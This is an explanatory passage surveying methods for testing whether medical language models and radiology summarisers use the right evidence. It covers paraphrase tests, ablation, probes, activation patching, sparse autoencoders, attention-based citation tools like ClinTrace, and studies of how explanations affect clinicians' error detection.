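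Models that answer questions about X-rays often change their answers when only the wording of the question changes. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested nine models on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings with the same meaning. Between 3 and 37 per cent of rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the data set. Replacing a medical term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6 to 8 per cent of answers. Rephrasing the question, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25 to 35 per cent.

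Consistent answers are not enough to show that a model has learned a medical fact. On one set of questions, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma changed its answers about half as often as the 4-billion-parameter version (9.4 against 18.2 per cent). But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency probably came from ignoring the image. Similarly, a summariser that wrote "pneumonia" after every "Right lower lobe" would be consistent whatever the patient's diagnosis. A test therefore has to check that the output changes when the medical content changes, as well as that it stays the same when only the wording does.

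### Blocking cross-attention to chosen words

Blocking cross-attention can show which positions or heads carried the information to the decoder, which edits to the source can't. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) add minus infinity to the scores of chosen source tokens before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly 0. The analyst can apply this mask to one head, one layer or the whole decoder, without retraining.

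Information about the blocked word can still reach the decoder through other positions because of context mixing. Suppose blocking "consolidation" in all 144 heads lowers the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.80 to 0.65, and blocking the whole sentence lowers it to 0.20. Most of the information then came from other positions in the sentence, and a picture with a strong line to "consolidation" would have exaggerated that position's importance. Blocking the same number of tokens elsewhere in the report is a useful control, especially if the blocked tokens include an attention sink, because a large share of the head's weight then moves to other tokens.

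Cao and Wang tested the heads of a BART model fine-tuned to summarise news. They restricted each head to article words that matched the human summary, and compared the result with spreading the weights evenly. Restricting heads in the top layers helped most. In the top layer, the largest gain came from restricting 15 of the 16 heads together. Restricting all the heads in a layer had a different effect from the sum of restricting each one separately. Groups of heads are therefore worth blocking as well as single ones.

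When a second model chose which words to block, ROUGE-L on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 40.98 to 42.44. Human judges found the new summaries more informative in 36.0 per cent of comparisons and less informative in 19.3 per cent. They found them more faithful to the article in only 10.0 per cent and less faithful in 7.3 per cent, with ties in the rest. On the BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, which copy less from the source, ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) was practically unchanged, at 22.30 and 22.31. Cross-attention clearly affects which content a summary covers, but these results provide much less evidence that it determines whether the model interprets that content correctly, which is what matters for a word like "pneumonia".

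### When edited reports mislead

Edits can leave a report that no radiologist would write. If the sentence about consolidation is deleted but the next one reads "This has worsened since the previous image", the model may respond to the broken reference rather than to the missing finding. An edit may also leave evidence in place, for example if the reason for the examination still mentions a recent pneumonia.

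Editing a medical image can leave traces that a model reacts to, and can fail to remove the finding it was meant to erase. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with erased lesions and matched control edits. Training a model on edited images roughly doubled its sensitivity to an unfamiliar kind of editing trace, wherever in the image the trace occurred. Two human readers examined 32 images from which the researchers had erased a lesion, and reported a clinical finding in 35 of the 64 readings (54.7 per cent). The researchers had set a limit of 10 per cent in advance. Without the control edits and the readers, they could easily have mistaken a reaction to the editing for a reaction to the lesion, or blamed the model for reporting something that was still visible.

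*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for editing text. A language model is instructed to make the intended change and leave everything else as it was, including awkward phrasing, and it may label an edit infeasible. A second model receives only the original, the rewrite and the intended change, and checks whether the edit succeeded. The researchers allow one correction to a failed rewrite and discard it if it fails again. For radiology reports, a radiologist should also read a sample of the rewrites and say whether pneumonia is still a reasonable diagnosis. The analyst should report how many edits failed, because the reports that are easy to edit may not be typical.

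### Words the decoder would write anyway

Before testing whether a diagnosis rests on the right evidence, it helps to check whether it depends on the source at all. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, did this for news summaries by comparing three sets of predictions for each next word:

- the fine-tuned BART summariser with the full article
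- the same summariser with no article, only the summary so far
- the original BART, before fine-tuning, also with only the summary so far

They measured the distance between two sets of predictions by summing the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary, which gives a number from 0 to 2. They counted a word as one the decoder could write from language patterns alone if both predictions made without the article were within 0.5 of the full model's.

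On the BBC articles, 17.6 per cent of tokens fell into this group, and 69.6 per cent clearly needed the article. Prepositions and words like "the" made up about half of the first group, which also included names. For example, in a summary about the London mayoral election, the decoder could write "Khan" after "Sadiq" without the article. Another 2.1 per cent of tokens were predictable without the article only after fine-tuning. These came from stock phrases in the training summaries, such as the opening of a series of "letters from African journalists".

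The same comparison needs only two extra runs for a radiology summariser. Suppose that, after "Right lower lobe", the model gives "pneumonia" 0.60, "atelectasis" 0.25 and everything else 0.15 without a source, and 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 with the full report. Counting "everything else" as one word, the distance is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the decoder could largely predict "pneumonia" without the report. Impressions contain so many stock sentences that the share of words predictable in this way may well be higher than in news.

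For the words that did need the article, Xu and Durrett tested several ways of ranking the source words by importance, including last-layer attention. They gave the model only the top-ranked words or sentences, or hid them, and measured how well it could still predict its own next word. A gradient method worked best overall. They replaced hidden words with BART's mask symbol, which was used in pretraining, because deleting single words would usually have made the sentence ungrammatical. The methods gave similar results whether the researchers removed whole sentences or isolated words, which is some evidence that unnatural input did not distort the comparison.

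Finding the right evidence isn't enough, as one of their examples shows. An article said that dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin's horse would retire after the Olympics. The model combined the relevant sentences and wrote that Dujardin herself would retire. An influence test would correctly identify those sentences as the source of the statement, but the model had got the relation between them wrong.

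### Removing the image, then the key sentences

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The More, The Better?*, used input removal to test whether radiology summarisers that receive both the Findings and the X-ray use the X-ray. For LLaVA-1.5, a general model that they fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, replacing the X-ray with a black image lowered the ROUGE-L of the Impressions only from 44.32 to 44.08. A black image is unnatural input, so they also tried using the same typical X-ray for every patient. ROUGE-L was then 44.29, so the model was ignoring the image.

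Two medical experts, each with more than 20 years of experience, looked at 50 reports from each of two data sets, MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert. They judged that the Impression could be written without the image in 94 per cent of the MIMIC-CXR cases and 88 per cent of the CheXpert cases. The Findings usually contain everything needed to write the Impression, so training does little to make the model use the image.

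To create cases where the image was necessary, Sim and colleagues selected diagnoses on which automatic labels for the Findings, the Impression and the image agreed. They removed the sentences supporting those diagnoses from the Findings, then trained and tested models on the edited data. They also tried training in two stages, starting with the layer that converts image information for the language model. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for LLaVA-1.5.

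| Training | Full Findings, real X-ray | Full Findings, black image | Key sentences removed, real X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 44.32 | 44.08 | 27.27 |
| Image layer, then language model | 44.06 | 33.87 | 30.19 |

The two models score almost the same when the input is complete, although only the second depends on the image. When the key sentences are missing, a score for correct diagnoses differs more, at 28.03 for the first model and 38.20 for the second. The results for full and shortened Findings come from different sets of reports, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure the effect of the missing sentences.

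The attention weights were consistent with the ablation. The model that did not use the X-ray gave it extremely low attention weights, and the two-stage model gave it higher ones. This is good evidence about which input each model uses. Testing whether a model has learned a medical fact would require a further test, such as pairing one patient's Findings with an X-ray that shows the same disease in a different place.

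### Fill-in-the-blank tests of stored knowledge

The tests so far measure what a model does with a report. Other tests, such as fill-in-the-blank tests, check for facts stored in its parameters. The model completes a sentence such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as ___", and the researcher compares the answer with a medical database.

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, built a test called BioLAMA from 49,000 such facts. The best of three BERT-like models ranked a correct answer first 7.28 per cent of the time and in its top five 18.51 per cent of the time. On facts from UMLS, a large database of medical terms and relations, its first answer was correct 8.25 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 9.67 per cent.

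The answers also depended heavily on the sentence template. For several rare tumours, the model listed "pain" or "headache" as symptoms, which was sometimes correct. When Sung and colleagues hid the name of the disease or drug, the new distribution of answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the original for all the language models. BERT's accuracy changed least when the researchers replaced names with synonyms, but BERT also had the strongest bias towards the template, so it seems to have been consistent mainly because the name had little effect on its answers. Any test of "Pneumonia affects the ___" needs the same control, because a model that answers "lung" for every disease would get it right.

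*Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented MedLAMA, a set of 1,000 questions for each of 19 relations. One relation links a disease to its anatomical site, which makes it the closest match to the claims about pneumonia. A harder subset leaves out questions whose answer overlaps with the name in the question, as "pleura" does with "pleural effusion".

Only 2.6 per cent of the answers are a single token, so methods that fill one blank at a time do badly. Meng and colleagues instead compared the encoder's vector for the question with its vectors for all the possible answers. They first fine-tuned the encoder for less than a minute on 10,000 ordinary sentences from medical abstracts, training it to match the beginning of each sentence with its end. The table shows the percentage of questions for which a correct answer was in the top ten.

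| Model | Earlier ranking method | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.73 | 6.96 |
| BlueBERT | 1.39 | 19.87 |
| BioBERT | 3.03 | 15.46 |
| PubMedBERT | – | 24.31 |

BERT's score rose more than ninefold, but Meng and colleagues concluded that the knowledge came from BERT's original pretraining, not the extra sentences. A low score may therefore mean that the test failed to extract a fact the model has learned.

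Current language models do much better on questions with fixed choices. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two compounds belongs to a given class of drugs. Llama-3.1-8B got 90 per cent right and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, got 92 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But the researchers chose the wrong options at random, which can make a question very easy. In one example, the alternative to the drug ergotamine was Araldite, a resin used as glue.

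*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) uses true-or-false statements, and creates the false ones by replacing one term of a UMLS fact. Its terms include body parts. The choice of replacement strongly affects how difficult a test of anatomy is, since rejecting "Pneumonia affects the kidney" takes much less knowledge than rejecting "Pneumonia affects the pleura".

A fine-tuned summariser is harder to test with questions because it has learned to write Impressions and may produce one for any input. Meng and colleagues' method needs only the encoder, so an analyst could apply it to a BERT2BERT summariser before and after fine-tuning. If the scores for anatomical sites were equally high both times, the knowledge came from pretraining. Even then, the test wouldn't show that the model uses this knowledge when it writes a summary.

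### Trained probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. An analyst could train one to predict the organ a disease affects from the encoder's vector for the disease's name. High accuracy might mean that the vectors contain this information, but the probe might also have memorised the answer for each name.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is accurate because it has memorised the answers. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes that predict parts of speech,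 such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large one can learn random labels almost as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a control, but objects that random labels don't resemble natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always gets the same label in the control task. Selectivity is still used as a check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends interpreting a probe's accuracy alongside its selectivity.

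When the facts link diseases to organs, the analyst can also test the probe on diseases it did not see in training, so that it cannot succeed by memorising the training examples. The analyst should put disease names that give away the organ in a separate group.

Khwaja and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish two opposite classes of drugs, such as alpha-agonists and alpha-antagonists. When they summed the vectors for all the tokens in the class name, accuracy was near-perfect in every layer and perfect even before the first layer. They concluded that the model's input vectors already encode the meaning. A simpler explanation is that the probe only had to tell two different phrases apart, which requires no knowledge of pharmacology. Their test with stimulants and depressants has the same weakness. Testing the probe on drug classes it had not seen would have been more convincing.

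### Swapping internal activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests whether the information affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that should lead to different outputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

Khwaja and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same two answers. One asked which compound is a vasoconstrictor (a drug that narrows blood vessels) and the other which is a bronchoconstrictor (one that narrows the airways), so the correct answer switched. Let $D$ be the model's score for the first question's correct answer minus its score for the other answer. The effect of a swap is

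$$E = \frac{D_{\text{swapped}} - D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}} - D_{\text{second}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the first answer. If $D$ is 4 for the first question, −4 for the second and 2 after the swap, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75.

Swapping vectors at the name of the drug class had a clear effect in roughly the first ten of 32 layers, mostly at tokens in the middle of the name. Swapping the output of several neighbouring feed-forward networks at once gave an average maximum effect of 0.76, close to the 0.80 for the last token of the question. The researchers took this as evidence that early layers store knowledge about drug classes. But swapping the vectors for a name in an early layer is nearly the same as swapping the words of the question, so a large effect there is expected wherever the model stores its knowledge.

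*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) applied activation swapping, removal of whole layers, and other methods to five language models. In Llama3.3-70B, the first half of the layers processed most of the medical knowledge. The model's vectors for drugs grouped better by medical specialty than by how the drugs work. That pattern could arise because drugs from the same specialty tend to appear in the same texts.

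To test a summariser, the analyst could run the "consolidation" and "scarring" versions of the invented report, then copy the output of one cross-attention head from the first run into the second. If "pneumonia" becomes much more likely in the second run, that head carries information that matters for the diagnosis. The swap is better evidence about the head than its attention weights are, but it doesn't show whether the information is a medical relation or a word association. The results also depend on the inputs, the size of the swapped part and the measure of change. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier advice to treat a successful swap as evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up rather than a full explanation of how the model works.

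### Sparse autoencoders on radiology models

A model's internal vectors mix many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few "features" in a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as a pleural effusion.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, a model that writes the Findings section of a report from chest X-rays (*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, 2025). GPT-4o described each feature from examples, and a language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 features (1.8 per cent) had an F1 score above 0.75, while 7,500 (46 per cent) scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The clear features included ones for chest tubes,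 calcified or twisted aortas and the use of the word "however". GPT-4o was given only text, so it may have missed features that respond to something in the image.

Bouzid and colleagues then strengthened selected features while the model wrote its reports. This caused more unintended changes than intended ones. For the most successful feature, only 11.3 per cent of reports changed solely in the intended way. When they strengthened the feature for pleural effusion in one report, the model added a small effusion but also changed a possible infection to probable atelectasis. They attribute this to the known correlation between effusion and atelectasis. An effusion can compress the lung and cause atelectasis, so the model might have learned either the mechanism or the co-occurrence.

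Switching features off gives more direct evidence of what they do. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) switched off one feature at a time in three models that write reports from X-rays, and counted clinical errors, such as false findings and wrong locations, on 100 validation cases. They then suppressed the features that caused errors and amplified those that prevented them. A combined quality score rose by 5.4, 7.2 and 17.0 per cent in the three models. The helpful features overlapped strongly between models, but the harmful ones were specific to each, so a feature linked to wrong locations in one summariser can't be assumed to exist in another. A feature could reduce location errors just by making the model mention fewer locations, which wouldn't require any knowledge of anatomy.

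Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature in MedGemma that responded to how a question was phrased. In 158 cases where rewording had changed the answer, removing the feature's contribution undid an average of 45 per cent of the shift between "yes" and "no", but fully reversed the change in only 15 per cent of cases. So the feature was partly responsible for the model's contradictory answers about disease.

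Researchers have also applied the method to image-only models. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8 per cent of such a model's performance on other tasks using ten features. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) reports features for piercings and bowel obstruction, but also one for X-rays of women with no disease, which combines two unrelated properties. A feature's label is therefore only a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

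An analyst can test that hypothesis with the paired reports. If a summariser has a feature for current consolidation, that feature should be active for "airspace opacity" and inactive for consolidation that has cleared. Switching it off should make "pneumonia" less likely in summaries of the reports with consolidation and have little effect on summaries of those with only an effusion.

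## Using attention to cite sources and flag unsupported statements

Attention weights could help a clinician check a summary, even though they can't show that the model has learned a medical fact. A display could link each statement to the source sentence that received the most attention, and flag statements for which no source sentence received much. Most new summarisers are decoder-only, so their attention weights have to come from self-attention.

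### Attention to the source in a decoder-only model

Each time a decoder-only model predicts a token, every head spreads its attention weight over the instruction, the source and the output so far. The weights on the source tokens take the place of cross-attention. They form a block inside the self-attention matrix, with output positions as rows and source positions as columns.

In the code below, `ids` contains the prompt (the instruction and the source) followed by the finished summary. The prompt has `p` tokens, and the source occupies positions `a` through `b - 1`.

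```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(input_ids=ids, output_attentions=True)

att = torch.stack(out.attentions, dim=1)[0]
to_source = att[:, :, p-1:-1, a:b]
```

The model still needs the eager backend, and the one-position shift still applies. The rows start at `p-1` because the model predicts the first output token from the last token of the prompt.

As with T5Gemma 2, the source weights alone don't sum to 1. Unlike in an encoder, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the vector at "effusion" can hold information from "No", but not the other way round. No encoder finishes mixing the source before the decoder starts, so a line to "consolidation" in an early layer leads to a vector that still mostly represents that word, while the same line in a late layer leads to a much more mixed one.

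### How ClinTrace works

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, present ClinTrace, which uses these weights to produce both citations and warnings without any extra training. It splits the source into sentences and averages the weights over all layers and heads. For output token $t$ and source token $i$, call this average $\bar{a}_t(i)$. ClinTrace adds up the averages within each source sentence $S$, assigns the output token to the sentence with the largest total, and keeps that total as the token's score:

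$$c_t = \max_{S} \sum_{i \in S} \bar{a}_t(i)$$

The invented report might give these totals:

| Output token | "Heart size is normal." | "No pleural effusion." | "Consolidation in the right lower lobe." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| lower | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| lobe | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| pneumonia | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| full stop | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

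Four of the five tokens go to the consolidation sentence and one goes to the effusion sentence. ClinTrace cites every source sentence whose share of the tokens meets a threshold. It would cite only the consolidation sentence at a threshold of one half, but both sentences at one fifth. The article doesn't give the threshold that Yan and colleagues used.

The groundedness score of a statement combines the scores of its tokens. Here, the token scores have a mean of 0.029 and a maximum of 0.040. A low score means that no source sentence received much attention, which ClinTrace takes as a sign that the statement may be unsupported. If the source includes an image, ClinTrace treats it as one block and cites it when its average weight passes a separate threshold.

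In this example, the copied words "right lower lobe" determine the citation. The word "pneumonia", the only interpretation in the summary, was matched to a different sentence, but its vote did not change the citation. If the model had wrongly written "Right lower lobe atelectasis", the same three words would probably have produced the same citation.

### The citation results

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on 1,603 MIMIC-CXR radiology reports and 1,662 online consultations between patients and doctors, 257 of which included an image. Two models wrote the summaries: Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which was fine-tuned on medical images and text. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the source sentences for each statement. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the citations for the radiology reports matched those labels.

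| Method | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ClinTrace | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| The model names its own sources | 28.5 | 32.6 |
| Similarity, using the model's own encoder | 34.9 | 36.3 |
| Similarity, using CLIP | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| Random choice | 27.3 | 28.0 |

On the text-only consultations, ClinTrace scored 88.5 and 94.1 but found exactly the right set of source sentences for only about 60 per cent of statements, compared with 76 and 92 per cent in radiology.

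These are good results, but the comparison probably overstates ClinTrace's advantage. Impressions often repeat words from the Findings, so a reasonable similarity method should do much better than random choice. CLIP is a model for matching images with captions, so it is a poor tool for comparing two clinical sentences. Yan and colleagues used a dedicated sentence-similarity model in their next experiment, but not in this one.

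The reference citations also depend on one language model's judgement. The researchers checked 100 items by hand and describe the agreement as consistent with earlier work, but give no figure. Human annotations like those medical coders made for diagnosis codes would be a stronger standard, but they too would only show that the citations are plausible.

### Detecting unsupported statements

Claude also labelled statements as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and the researchers counted partly supported statements as unsupported. The next table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported statement looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5.

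| Score | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, mean of the tokens | 0.518 | 0.767 |
| Attention, maximum of the tokens | 0.586 | 0.727 |
| Text similarity | 0.697 | 0.764 |

Text similarity measures how closely a statement resembles the most similar source sentence. Attention did about as well as text similarity for HuatuoGPT and clearly worse for Qwen3-8B.

Yan and colleagues tried six ways of combining the token scores and used the best one for each model, the mean for HuatuoGPT and the maximum for Qwen3-8B. They chose these methods using the same results they present, not a separate set of reports. With the mean, Qwen3-8B's score would have been close to chance.

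They attribute the difference between the models to medical fine-tuning. That may be right, but HuatuoGPT builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model than Qwen3-8B, so HuatuoGPT and Qwen3-8B differ in more than their medical training. Comparing HuatuoGPT with Qwen2.5-VL would test the explanation properly.

Withholding the lowest-scored 20 per cent of HuatuoGPT's statements raised the share of supported statements from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. The counts behind these percentages give a clearer idea of what this would mean in practice:

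| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 1,850 | 1,150 | 3,000 |
| Withheld | about 110 | about 490 | 600 |
| Still shown | about 1,740 | about 660 | 2,400 |

About 82 per cent of flagged statements were unsupported, so a flag would be a useful prompt to check. But the flags caught only 43 per cent of the unsupported statements, and more than a quarter of the statements without a flag were unsupported. For Qwen3-8B, withholding statements raised the share from 62.2 per cent to at most 65 per cent.

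### What the groundedness score may be measuring

A statement's position in the summary could explain part of the result. In one of the article's examples, the scores of four consecutive statements were 0.027, 0.023, 0.020 and 0.016. The last statement linked the patient's infertility to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody had mentioned in the consultation, so the low score was useful. But scores tend to fall through a summary anyway, because each new output token can also receive some of the attention weight. Invented explanations also tend to come at the end. A rule that always flagged the last statement might therefore do quite well, and Yan and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a rule.

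The score can also miss errors that matter medically. One report described a right pleural effusion that had decreased and a left one that was unchanged. Qwen3-8B merged them into "stable or decreased", which scored 0.022, the same as a correct statement about the heart in that summary. The highest score in the summary, 0.035, went to the heading "IMPRESSION:", which Claude labelled unsupported. The evaluation should leave out headings like this, since they contain no medical claim.

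In Yan and colleagues' results, 63 per cent of HuatuoGPT's correctly cited statements were supported, compared with 42 per cent of the incorrectly cited ones. This suggests a looser connection than they describe when they call correct citations, high groundedness and supported statements three views of the same signal. ClinTrace can find the right source sentence for a statement that misreports it, as it did for more than a third of HuatuoGPT's correctly cited statements.

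The equivalent figures for Qwen3-8B were 58 and 42 per cent. Both are below the 62.2 per cent that the article gives for all of that model's statements, so the figures cannot all describe the same set of statements. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Citing sources by removing them

ClinTrace's citations rest on attention weights, and a high weight doesn't have to mean a large influence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure influence by removing random selections of source sentences and recording how the probability $p$ of a fixed statement changes. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

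$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the sentence's influence score. The fitting method sets many scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a source of 98 sentences.

Suppose the statement is "pneumonia", $b$ is −3, and the scores are 0 for the heart sentence, 0.1 for the effusion sentence and 4 for the consolidation sentence. With the full report, the sum is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. Without the consolidation sentence, the sum is −2.9 and the probability is 0.05. This method is practical because radiology reports are short. A report with five sentences has only 32 possible selections, so the analyst can run all of them.

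The researchers also ranked sentences by attention averaged over all layers and heads, the same kind of average that ClinTrace uses. On news summaries and question answering, this performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. ClinTrace may therefore not work for a third model, even though its citation scores were good for two.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, offer a compromise called AT2. Instead of averaging the heads equally, they learn a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for head $h$ in layer $l$, depending on how well its attention predicts the effect of removals. The score of source sentence $s$ is

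$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the sentence, added over its tokens and averaged over the output tokens of the statement. Learning the coefficients took 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new statement took less than half the time of a single run.

AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as removing source text many times and fitting a new formula for each example. It also worked on tasks outside its training data. The tests included news summaries but no clinical text, so a hospital would need to check AT2's results against the effects of removing text from its own reports.

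A source sentence can influence a statement without supporting it. ContextCite should identify the referring doctor's question if that is what led the model to write "pneumonia", but a clinician needs to know whether anything in the Findings supports the diagnosis. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the most influential sentences and asked whether they supported its answer. Its judgments predicted which answers were correct better than when it was given the whole source. A summariser could likewise flag a statement when the sentences that most influenced it don't support it.

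### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even an accurate citation is useful only if it helps the reader notice mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw pictures of the X-ray regions behind them. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions.

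| AI support | Change in accuracy from the 73.0 per cent baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. This is discouraging because the bias was visible in the pictures. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

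In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested text explanations as well as heatmaps. They asked 85 doctors and medical students to each judge a model's suggested findings on 80 chest X-rays. Participants preferred the text explanations, but when the suggestion was wrong, they made more mistakes with text alone than with heatmaps. They did worst when a wrong suggestion came with a mostly correct explanation. When that explanation was text, they were 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the model than when they had no explanation.

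A correct citation for an unsupported statement could mislead in the same way. A reader who clicks on "Pleural effusions stable or decreased" sees two real sentences about effusions and may not notice that the summary has merged them. No study here tested whether attention-based citations mislead readers like this, but HuatuoGPT's output shows that unsupported statements with correct citations would be common.

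Other research gives mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

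Withholding doubtful output has its own risks. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians similar cases. For one group, the system hid its wrong predictions and notified the clinicians it was leaving the decision to them.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
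| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. The experiment concerned diagnoses rather than sentences in a summary, but it is a good reason to show a doubtful statement with a warning instead of removing it, which Yan and colleagues suggest as one option. The experiment also assumed a system that caught every wrong prediction, while ClinTrace missed more than half of the unsupported statements.

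### What a display for clinicians may claim

Links to the source can save time. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot study of summaries for heart failure patients, physicians often reviewed records faster with linked summaries and were no less accurate. Becker's reports in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original note. But readers may not follow the links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on links to sources, and *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that the mere presence of citations can make an answer seem verified. Printing the source sentence next to the statement would at least remove the need to click.

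The wording of the display should match the method behind it. For attention-based citations, a fair label would be:

> While writing this statement, the model gave most attention to the highlighted text. Please check that the text supports it.

A label such as "evidence" or "verified" would claim too much. If the developers have measured influence by removing sentences, they can write in the label that the statement became much less likely without the highlighted text, but the statement may still be wrong.

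A warning should include error rates measured on the hospital's own model and reports, because the two models differed so much. With HuatuoGPT's results, for example, the hospital could tell readers that about four in five flagged statements and about one in four unflagged statements were not fully supported. The figure for unflagged statements matters more for safety, because readers are likely to take a missing flag as reassurance. The warning should leave out the raw groundedness score, since a reader could easily mistake 0.02 for a 2 per cent chance that the statement is right.

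Citations also can't show what a summary has left out, because an omitted finding has no statement to click on. *CARE* (2026) presents a system that flags source sentences missing from the summary. In a small study with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, the share of omitted content that either the clinician or the system had identified rose from 50.4 to 79.0 per cent. This measure counts every relevant flag as a success, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The clinicians' own detection rate did not improve significantly.

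A better test would be to plant known errors and omissions in real summaries, then compare how many of them clinicians correct with and without the display. The test should count errors in unflagged statements separately, because the absence of a flag could reassure clinicians and lead them to miss more of these errors.
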